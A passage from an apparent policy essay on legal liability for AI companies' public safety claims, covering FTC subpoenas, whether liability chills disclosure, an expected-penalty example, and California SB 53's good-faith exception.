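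That complaint deserves some weight, because the administration had already fought Anthropic over military use of its models, and the FTC's chair helps lead the president's AI task force. But OpenAI received a subpoena too, and both companies had recently disclosed serious incidents. Subpoenas are a way to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone. If the FTC brings a case, it should publish the conflicting statements side by side so people can judge whether it applied the same standard to both companies.

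### Does liability make companies say less?

Companies are less likely to make a false statement if they make fewer specific ones. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess serious risks appropriately", the Midas Project could not have criticized it for missing tiers. American securities law gives lawyers a similar reason to be cautious about what companies disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence.

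Evidence from other industries partly supports this objection. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure and found that companies gave investors less information afterwards. But Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies were more likely to speak early when their earnings were very bad, which he attributed partly to fear of lawsuits. Liability seems to make companies share less optional detail but disclose bad news that will come out anyway. Bad news about an internal AI model may never come out, so Skinner's finding is less reassuring for AI companies.

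The size of a penalty matters less than whether courts punish the right companies. Suppose the penalty for a false claim is 30 points and a liar has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected penalty for lying is 3 points, enough to deter the weak Northfield from a lie that saves it 2. Now suppose an honest company also has a 5% chance of being penalized by mistake. Its expected penalty is 1.5 points, more than the 1 point it gains from a truthful public statement, so it might stay silent. If the risk of a mistake falls to 1%, the expected penalty falls to 0.3 points and the statement is worth making again.

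According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers tried to reduce that risk by adding an exception to SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith. An engineer who carefully estimates a 2% risk doesn't break the law if a better test later shows 6%. A statement must meet both conditions, since an executive can sincerely believsomething without a reasonable basis.

Requiring companies to report specific facts is the better answer to silence. A company that has to report every serious incident, the share of changes that people review and the result of each promised assessment can't protect itself by being vague. It may still drop some voluntary commentary, which would be a loss, because Anthropic's most useful admissions have often gone beyond what the law required. Regulators could limit that loss by treating a prompt correction as evidence of good faith and saving the largest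 penalties for companies whose internal documents show they knew their statements were misleading.
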